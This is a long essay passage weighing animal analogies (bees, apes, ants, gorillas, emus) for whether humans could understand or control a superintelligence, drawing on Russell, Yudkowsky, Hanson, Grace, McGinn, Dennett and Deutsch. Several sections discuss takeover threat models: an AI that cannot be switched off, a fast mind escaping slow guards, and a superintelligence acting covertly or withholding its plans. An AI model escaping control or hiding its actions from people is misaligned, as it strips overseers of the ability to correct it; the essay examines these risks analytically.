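The bee therefore fails in different ways. If it doesn't know where the best trees are, another bee can tell it with a dance that indicates direction and distance. But the bee has no concept of payment. It starts looking for flowers in the new place and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't treat the truck as something that needs an explanation.

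A rented hive might contain 20,000 bees with up to 20 billion neurons between them, nearly a quarter as many as in a human brain. Five hives could have more neurons than the grower who rents them, but the bees still couldn't read the rental contract. This suggests that how neurons are connected matters far more here than how many there are.

### Nobody understands the whole economy

The grower doesn't understand the almond market completely either. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no one person has all the knowledge an economy depends on. Millions of people each know a little about their own circumstances, and prices let them coordinate without sharing everything they know. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

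Similarly, a higher fee for hives gives the almond grower a reason to economise on them, but the grower can't tell from the fee whether mites killed colonies in North Dakota or a neighbour planted another thousand acres. The beekeeper knows about the mites but may not know the price of almonds in Spain.

Bee colonies do something a little like this without money. The biologist Thomas Seeley found that a returning forager responds to how long she waits for another bee to unload her nectar. She is more likely to recruit others to the flowers if the wait is short, but if it is long, she does a different dance that gets more bees to help with unloading. The bee and the grower both respond to a local signal about a system that neither can see in full.

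Urban wrote about Keynesian economics, which is a theory, and not about the economy itself. A theory leaves out nearly everything about an economy to make the rest easier to think about, and a single student can learn it.

But that student starts with language, arithmetic and a textbook, all of which other people provided. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and Keynes published his main work in 1936, so people have had his theory for about 0.03% of that time. Nobody thinks the theory appeared because human brains improved in the 1930s.

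So part of the gap in Urban's comparison is between a bee and a civilisation. Urban himself says, in the first part of the essay, that collective intelligence, built up through language, writing and printing, is one of the major reasons humanity got so far ahead of other species. In the second part, he attributes the chimpanzee's trouble with skyscrapers to "a small difference in intelligence quality". But one person with a slightly better brain than a chimpanzee's could not have built a skyscraper or known how to.

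Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, makes the point more strongly, describing humanity as already collectively superintelligent and individual humans as only "smart-ish". It mentions a study in which most people, even those who often rode a bicycle, couldn't correctly draw its frame, pedals and chain.

Learning economics requires both a suitable brain and a culture to learn it from. A bee couldn't learn it even with every library in the world. But if we compare one bee with one economist, we credit the economist's brain with what the culture contributed. It would be fairer to ask whether human civilisation, with its books, instruments and specialists, could understand a superintelligence. Antikythera's chapter gives a good reason to ask about the group rather than one person, but no reason to think the answer is always yes.

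### How people differ from the bee

Howard's bees could show by their choices that they had learned a rule, but they couldn't ask why blue meant "one more" or what would happen with green. A person who doesn't follow an explanation can ask for a simpler one or an example, and can say which step confused them. They can also write the explanation down and return to it a year later, or divide it among colleagues. The physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't fully understand it, but they had it on paper and could keep reading.

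People can also examine an AI in ways that no bee can examine a person. They can run the same system a thousand times, change one word of a question to see how the answer changes, and record everything that happens inside the system. Explaining what they record is much harder, as KataGo's blind spot showed.

AI systems learn from human writing, whereas humans did not learn to think from anything bees produced. Antikythera's chapter calls language models compressed versions of humanity's collective intelligence, and concludes that they are human intelligence whether or not they resemble individual people. If that is right, a superintelligence developed from such a model would at least begin with many of our concepts.

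This advantage could shrink. A system that learned science with as little human help as KataGo had in learning Go might develop concepts that no human text contains. A shared starting point makes explanation easier, but it doesn't guarantee that two minds will have much in common later.

Beekeepers wouldn't need to explain contracts to bees even if the bees could understand them, because the bees pollinate the almonds anyway. A superintelligence might similarly be able to explain a plan to people but have no reason to. People would then fail to understand the plan because it hadn't been explained to them, even if they were capable of understanding it.

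### What defenders can still say

A defender of the comparison can reply that it was never meant to measure anything, only to show that a mind can live inside a system that controls its life without knowing that the system exists. The almond market determines where a bee spends February, whether a farmer sprays the flowers and how many other bees compete for them. On this view, people could also be living inside such a system without knowing it.

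This is the best use of the comparison, and it doesn't need a scale of intelligence or a claim that the gaps are equal. It also explains why people can't use introspection to check whether they understand everything important about the universe. They might feel sure and be wrong, as a bee would be if it felt sure it understood everything important about orchards.

The gap between bees and humans doesn't prove that there is room for a similar gap above us. Someone who can't read gets nothing from a book, while someone who can read can get through any book in the language, given a dictionary and enough time. Faster readers finish sooner, but they can't read any book that a slower reader couldn't eventually get through. Some thinkers believe that human thought crossed a similar line long ago. If they are right, bees are on the other side of it, and we learn little about our own limits by comparing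 ourselves with them.

People are also better than bees at noticing that they have missed something. In the 1840s astronomers saw that Uranus wasn't moving as predicted, worked out that an unknown planet might be pulling on it, and found Neptune close to where they had calculated. A superintelligence that did surprising things would leave people with similar unexplained results. They might not be able to explain these results, but they would know there was something to explain, whereas Urban's chimpanzee doesn't know this about the skyscraper.

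People could still miss a superintelligence's actions if the effects looked ordinary. If it raised the price of almonds by a few cents for its own reasons, growers would probably attribute the increase to the weather.

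## Comparisons with chimpanzees, ants and other animals

Urban uses a bumblebee to argue that people couldn't understand a superintelligence. Other writers use animals to argue about how far above Einstein a mind could be, who would end up in charge, whether faster thinking is enough for superintelligence, and whether a superintelligence would care what happens to people. Some of these comparisons are stronger than Urban's.

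### Einstein and the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a scale of intelligence he often drew in his lectures. He says people usually imagine a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues to the right, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and he thinks they differ far less from each other than the village idiot does from a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be way off on the right.

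Having the same brain parts doesn't show that two brains have similar abilities, because mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. Bostrom's argument from brain design itself depends on similar designs performing very differently, since it says that fairly small changes gave apes' descendants the ability to do physics. If so, the even smaller differences between people might also matter a lot.

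Many readers took the drawing as a forecast that AI would pass Einstein almost as soon as it matched an ordinary person. In chess, a program called Mac Hack played in tournaments about as well as a modest club player in 1967, and computers took another 30 years to beat the world champion. But in 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, went from random moves to far above the human level within days. How long AI takes to cross the human range evidently depends on the domain and the method. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated this time, though he says it was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

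He may still be right that Einstein is far below the top. But that claim is about minds nobody has built, and the positions of the mouse and the chimpanzee on the line are not evidence for it.

### Gorillas and emus

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described what he calls the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his premise that people control other species because of their intelligence. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Russell says that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

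In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo argues that people control the world because they can coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He adds that if AI systems become better at both and don't want to obey people, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI systems. Carlsmith adds that this control may not be enough to get the results people want.

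The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. In one of his fictional memoirs, a human building a bridge for the colony abandons the work to attack an animal whose tongue is specialised for eating ants. Conitzer considers several versions of such humans and concludes that none seems completely satisfactory, even from the ants' point of view.

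Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* gives examples in which the more intelligent side doesn't get what it wants. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have used force, but the cat would have fought back hard. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus, which scattered whenever the shooting began.

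The emus' victory was temporary. In 1934 the authorities offered a bounty instead of sending soldiers, and hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 birds in six months. Cat owners also regularly get their cats into carriers and to the vet. Cegłowski's examples show that intelligence isn't enough without hands, tools or helpers, and that the more intelligent side can fail at first, but not that it will keep failing when it can try another method.

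*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* applies Russell's comparison with gorillas to a narrower case, in which an AI at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain already has a goal that almost everyone opposes, and nobody can change the goal or switch the system off. Here the comparison only has to support the claim that the smarter side will probably win. It can't show that such a conflict will arise, because the gorillas' situation is not evidence of what goals an AI will have.

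### A dog that thinks a million times faster

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through a thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge doubts that the dog would gain any human insight from all this experience. He uses the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity", which correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence.

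He is probably right about the dog. People have kept dogs for at least 14,000 years and none has learned to read, so neither time nor living with educated people seems to be enough. But this only shows that speed can't make up for certain missing abilities. To extend the argument to humans, one would have to argue that they also lack an ability that a superintelligence could have.

Vinge also thinks that speed of thought can be dangerous. He imagines someone locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly, and expects the prisoner to find a way to escape over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them. Three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the guards.

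### Ants in the way and ants for hire

Hawking used ants to argue that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them. In an answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he describes someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while running a hydroelectric project. The ants die because the person is competent enough to carry out the project and its goals don't include protecting them.

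This analogy illustrates indifference well, but it assumes that the builder doesn't care about what lives in the valley, and real builders sometimes have to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and the builders finished it the next year, after biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers. People were no more or less intelligent than before, but the fish's prospects depended on what people valued and which laws they passed. The same would be true of people living alongside a superintelligence.

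A superintelligence that didn't care about people might still trade with them. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants, and people usually suppose this is because ants have nothing to offer or because we could simply take it. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks these reasons are wrong, since ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects and carry glue into tiny cracks, and nobody can force them to do this work.

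She estimates that a million ants would eat about 2 kg of food a day and might work for about $5 worth of food. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, they could carry about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. People can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, so they don't hire them. She thinks the comparison with AI fails because an AI could communicate with us.

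Cooperation between people and wild honeyguides supports her explanation. In parts of Mozambique, these birds lead people to bees' nests, and the people take the honey and leave wax for the birds. Honey hunters call the birds with a particular trill and grunt. In a 2016 study, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that this call raised the chance of being shown a nest to 54%, compared with 16% for other sounds. Honeyguides aren't nearly as intelligent as people, but one shared signal is enough to make the exchange work.

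Grace argues that trade needs very few concepts, so people might be able to negotiate with a superintelligence even if its concepts were far above ours. For example, if people could tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would gain.

She concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, whereas humans can't do everything ants can. This weakens her case for optimism. Horses could follow instructions and did useful work, but tractors and cars did it more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't guarantee that people could sell their work for enough to live on.

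### What apes and toddlers can do

Several of these comparisons treat human intelligence as a larger amount of something other animals also have. If so, people should outperform apes by a similar amount in every kind of thinking. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The children had been talking for about a year but couldn't read and hadn't started school.

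Each participant did the same set of 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of a reward after someone moved it, judge which of two amounts was larger, or pull in food with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to learn a solution by watching someone, use a person's hints to find a hidden reward, or work out what someone was trying and failing to do.

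| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees beat the children at combining quantities and at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than greater intelligence than apes in every area, and that they use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that distinguish human adults.

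The design may have exaggerated the social gap, because only the children were tested by a member of their own species and with a parent in the room. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and others reported that children and apes performed about equally on physical tasks at the age of two, but that children were ahead by four. The children may have learned more from adults by then, as Herrmann and colleagues would expect, or a larger brain may take longer to mature.

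Chimpanzees once seemed to beat even human adults at memory. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three mothers and their young with numerals that appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. The chimpanzees had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu, a young male, could do this with five numerals after seeing them for only a fifth of a second, and did much better than the human adults tested.

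But Ayumu had practised extensively and the adults hadn't practised at all. After Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two university students enough practice, both substantially outperformed him. *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, from the University of St Andrews' SEED Lab, reports a 2019 comparison that avoided this problem by using a task that needed little training. Chimpanzees performed about as well as seven-year-old children. Children that age have worse memories than adults but can learn to read, so poor memory is unlikely to be the main reason chimpanzees can't.

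In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested how chimpanzees reason by having them choose between two boxes, one of which held food. The researchers gave a hint about one box, then a hint about the other, and let the chimpanzee change its choice. A rattle was a weak hint, and a glimpse of the food through a window was a strong one. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence that an earlier hint had been misleading, such as seeing that a stone could have made the rattle.

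The same year, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often and sooner when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Krupenye published tests of pretence with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to empty one of them. Asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup in 34 of 50 trials. He usually preferred real juice when he had the choice, so he didn't simply believe that the pretend juice was real. The result is impressive, but it comes from one animal with a very unusual upbringing.

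### A difference of degree or of kind

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that animals are good at learning about things they can perceive, but argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as in "a puppy is to a dog as a calf is to a cow".

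One way to test whether an animal recognizes sameness is to show it two identical shapes and let it choose between another identical pair and a pair that don't match. The new shapes all look different from the old ones, so the animal has to match "same" with "same". Pigeons and baboons have learned versions of this test with pictures of 16 icons, but they do much worse with only two. Penn and his colleagues suggest that the animals compare how varied the pictures look, which is much easier with 16 icons. Researchers had a similar dispute about whether bees count shapes or respond to how busy an image is.

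The same problem affects tests of whether apes understand other minds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees watched someone who was wrong about where an object was. The chimpanzees looked towards the place where that person would expect to find it, even though they knew it was gone. This suggests that they understood the false belief. A sceptic can reply that they had learned a rule about behaviour, that people search where they last saw things.

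The recent experiments somewhat favour Darwin's view. Pretend juice leaves no visible trace, so Kanzi couldn't have found it by looking. A chimpanzee that discounts a rattle because of a stone seems to be judging how one piece of evidence bears on another, which is close to what Penn and his colleagues thought only humans could do. But Penn and his colleagues could still explain the chimpanzee's behaviour by simpler rules about noises and objects, and no ape has shown anything like the human ability to use analogies.

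If Darwin was right that human and animal minds differ only in degree, a machine might far surpass people by having more of the abilities they already have. Penn and his colleagues argue that humans gained a new kind of ability. If they are right, a machine would have to gain another new kind to surpass us as we surpass apes. The ape experiments don't show whether such an ability exists.

### Why species don't form a ladder

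Yudkowsky's line runs from the mouse through the chimpanzee to humans, and Urban's staircase has a similar order. In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues used the same kind of ordering, comparing fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if they were successive stages on the way to humans. They traced the habit to the *scala naturae*, the ancient idea that all living things form a single ladder.

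Evolution produces a branching tree rather than a ladder. Humans and chimpanzees descended from a common ancestor that lived some six million years ago, and both have been evolving since. An animal's place on the usual ladder also doesn't show how closely it is related to us, since mice are closer relatives of humans than dogs are.

Test results don't sort species into clear levels either. Researchers have since used all or part of Herrmann's set of tasks on ten more primate species and four parrot species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes overall. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for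 ravens, whose last common ancestor with apes lived about 300 million years ago.

These results are also a reason to interpret Herrmann's cautiously. If macaques and chimpanzees score almost the same on a set of tasks, the tasks may be too crude to detect a real difference in general ability between a chimpanzee and a child.

Given Hodos and Campbell's objection, the animals on Yudkowsky's line can't be read as a history that AI will continue, but their performance can still be compared. One can rank a mouse, a chimpanzee and a person at arithmetic without assuming anything about their ancestry, though the ranking may change with the task, as Kelly argued in his general objection to single scales.

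### Culture as the source of human power

If two-year-olds do no better than chimpanzees on tasks with sticks and cups, something that happens later must explain why humans have power stations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the explanation is cumulative culture. People copy skills from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, until a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone.

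He supports this with stories of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were starving in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Like the Yandruwandha, they ate cakes made from nardoo, a local fern, but they didn't know how to prepare it properly. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, while a companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

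According to Antikythera's chapter, Pirahã adults in the Amazon can walk into the jungle without tools and return three days later with fruit, nuts and small game. Most New Yorkers couldn't do this, although they have the same kind of brain. Carlsmith notes that a single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

A simple model shows how culture could turn a modest difference between species into a huge one. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of the skills that its parents had and invents n new ones. The number of skills eventually settles at

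n / (1 − f).

If each generation invents one skill and learns half of the old ones, the group ends up with two skills. If it learns 90%, it ends up with ten, and if it learns 99%, with a hundred. The groups are equally inventive and differ only in how well their members learn from each other, which is where the children in Herrmann's study were ahead.

On this account, people are ahead of apes mostly because human groups have thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and ape groups have very little. A single brilliant machine would be one mind compared with a whole civilisation, so it would not necessarily be as far ahead of humanity as humans are of apes. To get that far ahead, it might need to accumulate a comparable body of knowledge.

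The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a few key insights are rarely enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of posts mostly from 2008, he asked why Douglas Engelbart's team had not taken over the world. Engelbart saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding within a few years, and the team broke up.

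Hanson also thinks information now leaks more easily. Farmers and industrialists gained a smaller lead over their rivals than early life forms did, because others could copy them. Unlike apes, which can't copy a power station, people can often use a machine's discoveries. For example, one Go expert learned the ring attack by studying a program's games and used it to beat KataGo. However, an AI or its owners could keep such discoveries secret.

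### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked the kind of feedback that let human brains take over. He stressed cumulative advantage, in which each success makes the next more likely, and how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor. A computer mouse helps an engineer a little without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that designs a better AI has improved the designer.

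Culture also depends on having a brain that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife, Luella, began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk. When the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, Donald was imitating Gua's food calls. So even if culture explains most of what people can do, they have so much culture because of something about their brains.

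AI systems don't have to start a culture from nothing, because they learn from what people have written. They can also work in large groups. Carlsmith makes this point about non-human agents in general, and adds that a corporation without humans would not be limited by human abilities and values, as existing ones are. The culture argument is therefore much stronger against a single, highly intelligent AI than against a million cooperating copies of it. If those copies could also pass on what they learned with very little loss, f would be close to 1, and their knowledge could grow much faster than ours.

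Hanson still has a good point about the small insights, because a million copies may have to wait for experiments, and many of the details that make a tool work appear only when somebody uses it.

### Which similarity matters

The strength of an animal comparison depends on whether AI would share the feature that leads to its conclusion. In Russell's comparison, gorillas can't protect themselves from people because people are better at organising large groups and making technology. AI systems could gain the same advantage over us, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity and whether or not we can follow how they think. The gorilla comparison is therefore one of the more useful ones, at least as a warning about what could happen.

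In a more hopeful comparison, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested in 2015 that superintelligent machines might keep people as family pets. Dogs live comfortably with a more intelligent species because people are fond of them. That fondness probably comes from our evolution as animals that care for helpless young, and from many generations of breeding the friendliest dogs. A machine has neither history, and greater intelligence wouldn't create fondness, so its designers would have to produce something similar through training. Even fondness might not be enough, since people love pugs but have bred them with such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

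## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

A dog will never understand what a mortgage is. Philosophers disagree about whether there are also ideas that no human could understand. If there are, a superintelligence might have some of them, and it couldn't explain them to us.

### From other species to our own

The case that some ideas are beyond human understanding starts from biology. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, points out that the genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. He expects minds to work the same way, so whatever lets children learn a language so easily must also prevent other ways of thinking.

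Chomsky gives the example of a rat in a maze where the correct turns come at the prime-numbered junctions (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on). No amount of training helps, because the rat can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky calls questions that people can in principle answer *problems* and those that they can't *mysteries*. A mystery for one species needn't be one for another, and he adds that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

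In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its makeup limits what it can know. He noted that people readily accept this about every other species, and that nobody would be impressed by a proof that spiders must be able to discover the true laws of physics.

Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about people in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He imagined that everyone on Earth had a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk, count and wonder about the stars, but none of them would ever understand general relativity, even though it would still be true. Nagel concluded that there could likewise be truths that nobody alive can grasp.

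The comparison with other animals shows that there could be truths beyond human understanding, but not that there are any. It is reasonable to infer that humans have limits because every other species does, since it would be strange if evolution had produced one species without them. But the same reasoning would have led someone who had studied only other species to conclude that humans can't write. People might differ from other animals in a way that lets them grasp any concept, limited only by speed and memory.

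### McGinn on consciousness

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) gave this idea its usual name, *cognitive closure*. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp. He thinks that monkeys are closed to electrons and humans to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, in a way no more miraculous than how the liver makes bile. But he thinks people have only two ways to look for this property and that neither can succeed. You can learn from introspection what a pain feels like, but not how it depends on your neurons. Observing the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and he can't imagine any spatial arrangement that would explain a feeling.

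Scientists can often infer things they can't observe, such as molecules. McGinn replies that they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and that purely physical observations never require more than a physical explanation.

McGinn also uses the example of bats, which Nagel made famous in a 1974 paper. A full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would have to include a concept of that experience, and McGinn thinks humans can't form one. Nagel was more hopeful. He speculated that people might develop an objective way of describing experiences that would make them easier to relate to the brain.

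McGinn admits that centuries of failure don't prove that a problem is insoluble. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, Fodor noted that pessimists can point to those failures, while optimists can point to problems that looked hopeless until somebody had a good idea.

In a footnote, McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help us understand consciousness. He thinks our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still not understand it, as long as they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. In Fodor's phrase, they might be "smart in the wrong way". If McGinn is right, an AI could beat every human at every test and still not understand consciousness. His argument therefore gives little support to the claim that a more intelligent mind would automatically have ideas we can't grasp.

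McGinn also calls a problem *relatively* closed if only some kinds of mind can solve it, and *absolutely* closed if no possible mind can. He leaves open which term describes consciousness. Any idea that a superintelligence has already had could only be relatively closed to us, as arithmetic is to armadillos.

### Pencils, questions and theories that make no sense

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called McGinn's thesis embarrassing. He agreed that some things might be beyond human understanding but thought that McGinn had given up on explaining consciousness without looking at what cognitive scientists had discovered.

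Dennett points out that a human brain without tools probably can't grasp long division, let alone calculus. People manage both because they do part of the work on paper. A study of what people can understand would therefore have to look at people with notebooks and computers.

Dennett also objects to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas people are baffled by consciousness. He challenges McGinn to name a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn had suggested that children are often in this position for a while, but they grow out of it. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds would qualify if they existed, since a nine-year-old can ask whether anything travels faster than light.

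Another of Dennett's arguments is weaker. Chomsky and Fodor both say that people can parse infinitely many sentences of their own language, and Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentence that solves the problem of consciousness. But people can parse a sentence without understanding it. Anyone who speaks English can parse "every compact Hausdorff space is normal", though few know what it means. The sentence that solves the problem may also be too long for anyone to finish reading.

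In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with having one but being unable to feel that it makes sense. Quantum mechanics describes particles as being in two places at once. Physicists can't picture this, but they can use the equations to predict what particles will do. A true theory of consciousness might be like that. Vlerick and Boudry add that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, since people once felt that they understood why the Sun goes round the Earth.

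In a later paper with Taner Edis, they argued that people also get past the limits of their brains by using tools and metaphors and by working together. A physicist can use an instrument somebody else designed and a theorem somebody else proved, without being able to reproduce either.

Chomsky is less impressed by this kind of success. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one object could pull on another across empty space, though his own theory of gravity seemed to require it. Chomsky says that scientists responded by lowering their goal from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. The example is less discouraging than he suggests, because part of what Newton found inconceivable turned out to be false. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's instant pull with an effect that travels at the speed of light.

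### The case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his claim that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". On this view, a superintelligence would be another universal explainer, and people could eventually follow anything it understood.

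An argument from the theory of computation supports him:

1. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object.
2. A superintelligence would be a physical object, so a computer could run all its thinking as a program.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program, one step at a time.
4. A person could therefore work through any thought that a superintelligence had.

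The first step is a widely accepted conjecture about physics. The third is well established. Turing designed his imaginary machine in 1936 by analysing how a human clerk calculates on paper.

Chomsky replies to Deutsch that something infinite can still have limits. There are infinitely many English sentences, for example, but none of them is Greek. This is true, but it doesn't help Chomsky's case much, because an English speaker can translate nearly anything a Greek speaker says. Deutsch claims that every explanation can be translated in this way, so refuting him would require an explanation that can't be.

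Some people also find it very hard to learn things that others find easy, which seems to count against the theory that everyone can in principle understand anything. Asked about this on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch distinguished hardware from software. People with brain damage would need their hardware repaired, but if 24% of the population can't do a task like reading a driver's licence, he thinks the problem must be software, meaning what they have learned. The percentage alone doesn't show this, since short-sightedness is at least as common and is a physical problem with the eyes.

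### One word by hand

The pencil-and-paper argument looks different with numbers in it. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them every time it produces a token, or roughly one short word. That makes 200 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without sleeping, a person would need

200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 ≈ 6,300 years

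for a single token. (There are 31,557,600 seconds in a year.) An answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than six million years. Just writing down the model's 100 billion numbers, at 500 to a page on both sides of the paper, would produce a stack of paper about 10 km high.

One operation a second is also optimistic, because few people can multiply two long decimals in a second. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, each would do 25 operations per token, and they could finish the answer in about seven hours. In reality, they would spend most of their time passing results to each other.

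Someone who did finish would have a list of 1,000 numbers, each standing for a token. If the answer was a Finnish poem, they wouldn't know it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and produces good replies to Chinese questions. A common response is that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Even if that is right, the man still doesn't, and the question here is what the person would understand.

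A person can carry out every step of a piece of reasoning without understanding it. To understand a proof, for example, you have to know more than that each line follows from the last. You should be able to explain its main idea, use that idea on a different problem, and notice when someone gets it wrong. A person who computed a superintelligence's thoughts by hand might be unable to do any of this.

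Fodor raised a related difficulty in 1983. He accepted that a few elementary operations can be combined into a process of any complexity, but argued that this doesn't show that a mind could *learn* such a process from experience. A brain may have parts that could compute anything if suitably arranged, and still have no way to rearrange them so that it can understand a particular idea.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite memory and can't wipe their brains and load new programs, so how much they can hold limits which theories they can entertain. The discussion notes that AIs are finite too, though their limits may be much looser.

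Defenders of universality can reply that people get around their limited memory by compressing ideas. Most people can keep only a handful of separate things in mind at once, but a strong chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as one thing. Mathematicians do the same when they give a long construction a short name. Nobody knows whether every true explanation can be compressed into pieces that fit in a human mind. People understand the strategy of the busy beaver proof, though nobody could check every machine in it by hand. People might never understand an explanation with no such strategy, in which millions of details all mattered and none could stand for the others.

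### Whether better thinking is just faster thinking

Bostrom defined quality superintelligence by what people can't do in practice, so it can still be distinct from speed superintelligence even if people could in principle work through any thought with enough time and paper. Work that would take a person 6,300 years per token is a good example of what people can't do in practice.

The two also differ in what extra speed can achieve. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a billion takes nearly 32 years at one addition a second. Someone who notices that the numbers form 500,000,000 pairs (1 with 1,000,000,000, 2 with 999,999,999 and so on), each with a sum of 1,000,000,001, can multiply those two figures and finish within a few minutes. Someone who added fast enough could finish just as soon, so in this case more speed can substitute for better thinking.

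But sometimes no achievable speed is enough. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways to make 100 yes-or-no choices. A machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, roughly three times the age of the universe. A mind that saw a pattern in the problem might need only a few thousand steps.

*Superintelligence 5* observes that speed can be multiplied by a particular factor, but that it isn't obvious how to do the same with the quality of thinking. Counting the steps that a better idea saves gives a figure for only one problem. It could be ten for the next problem and a trillion for the one after.

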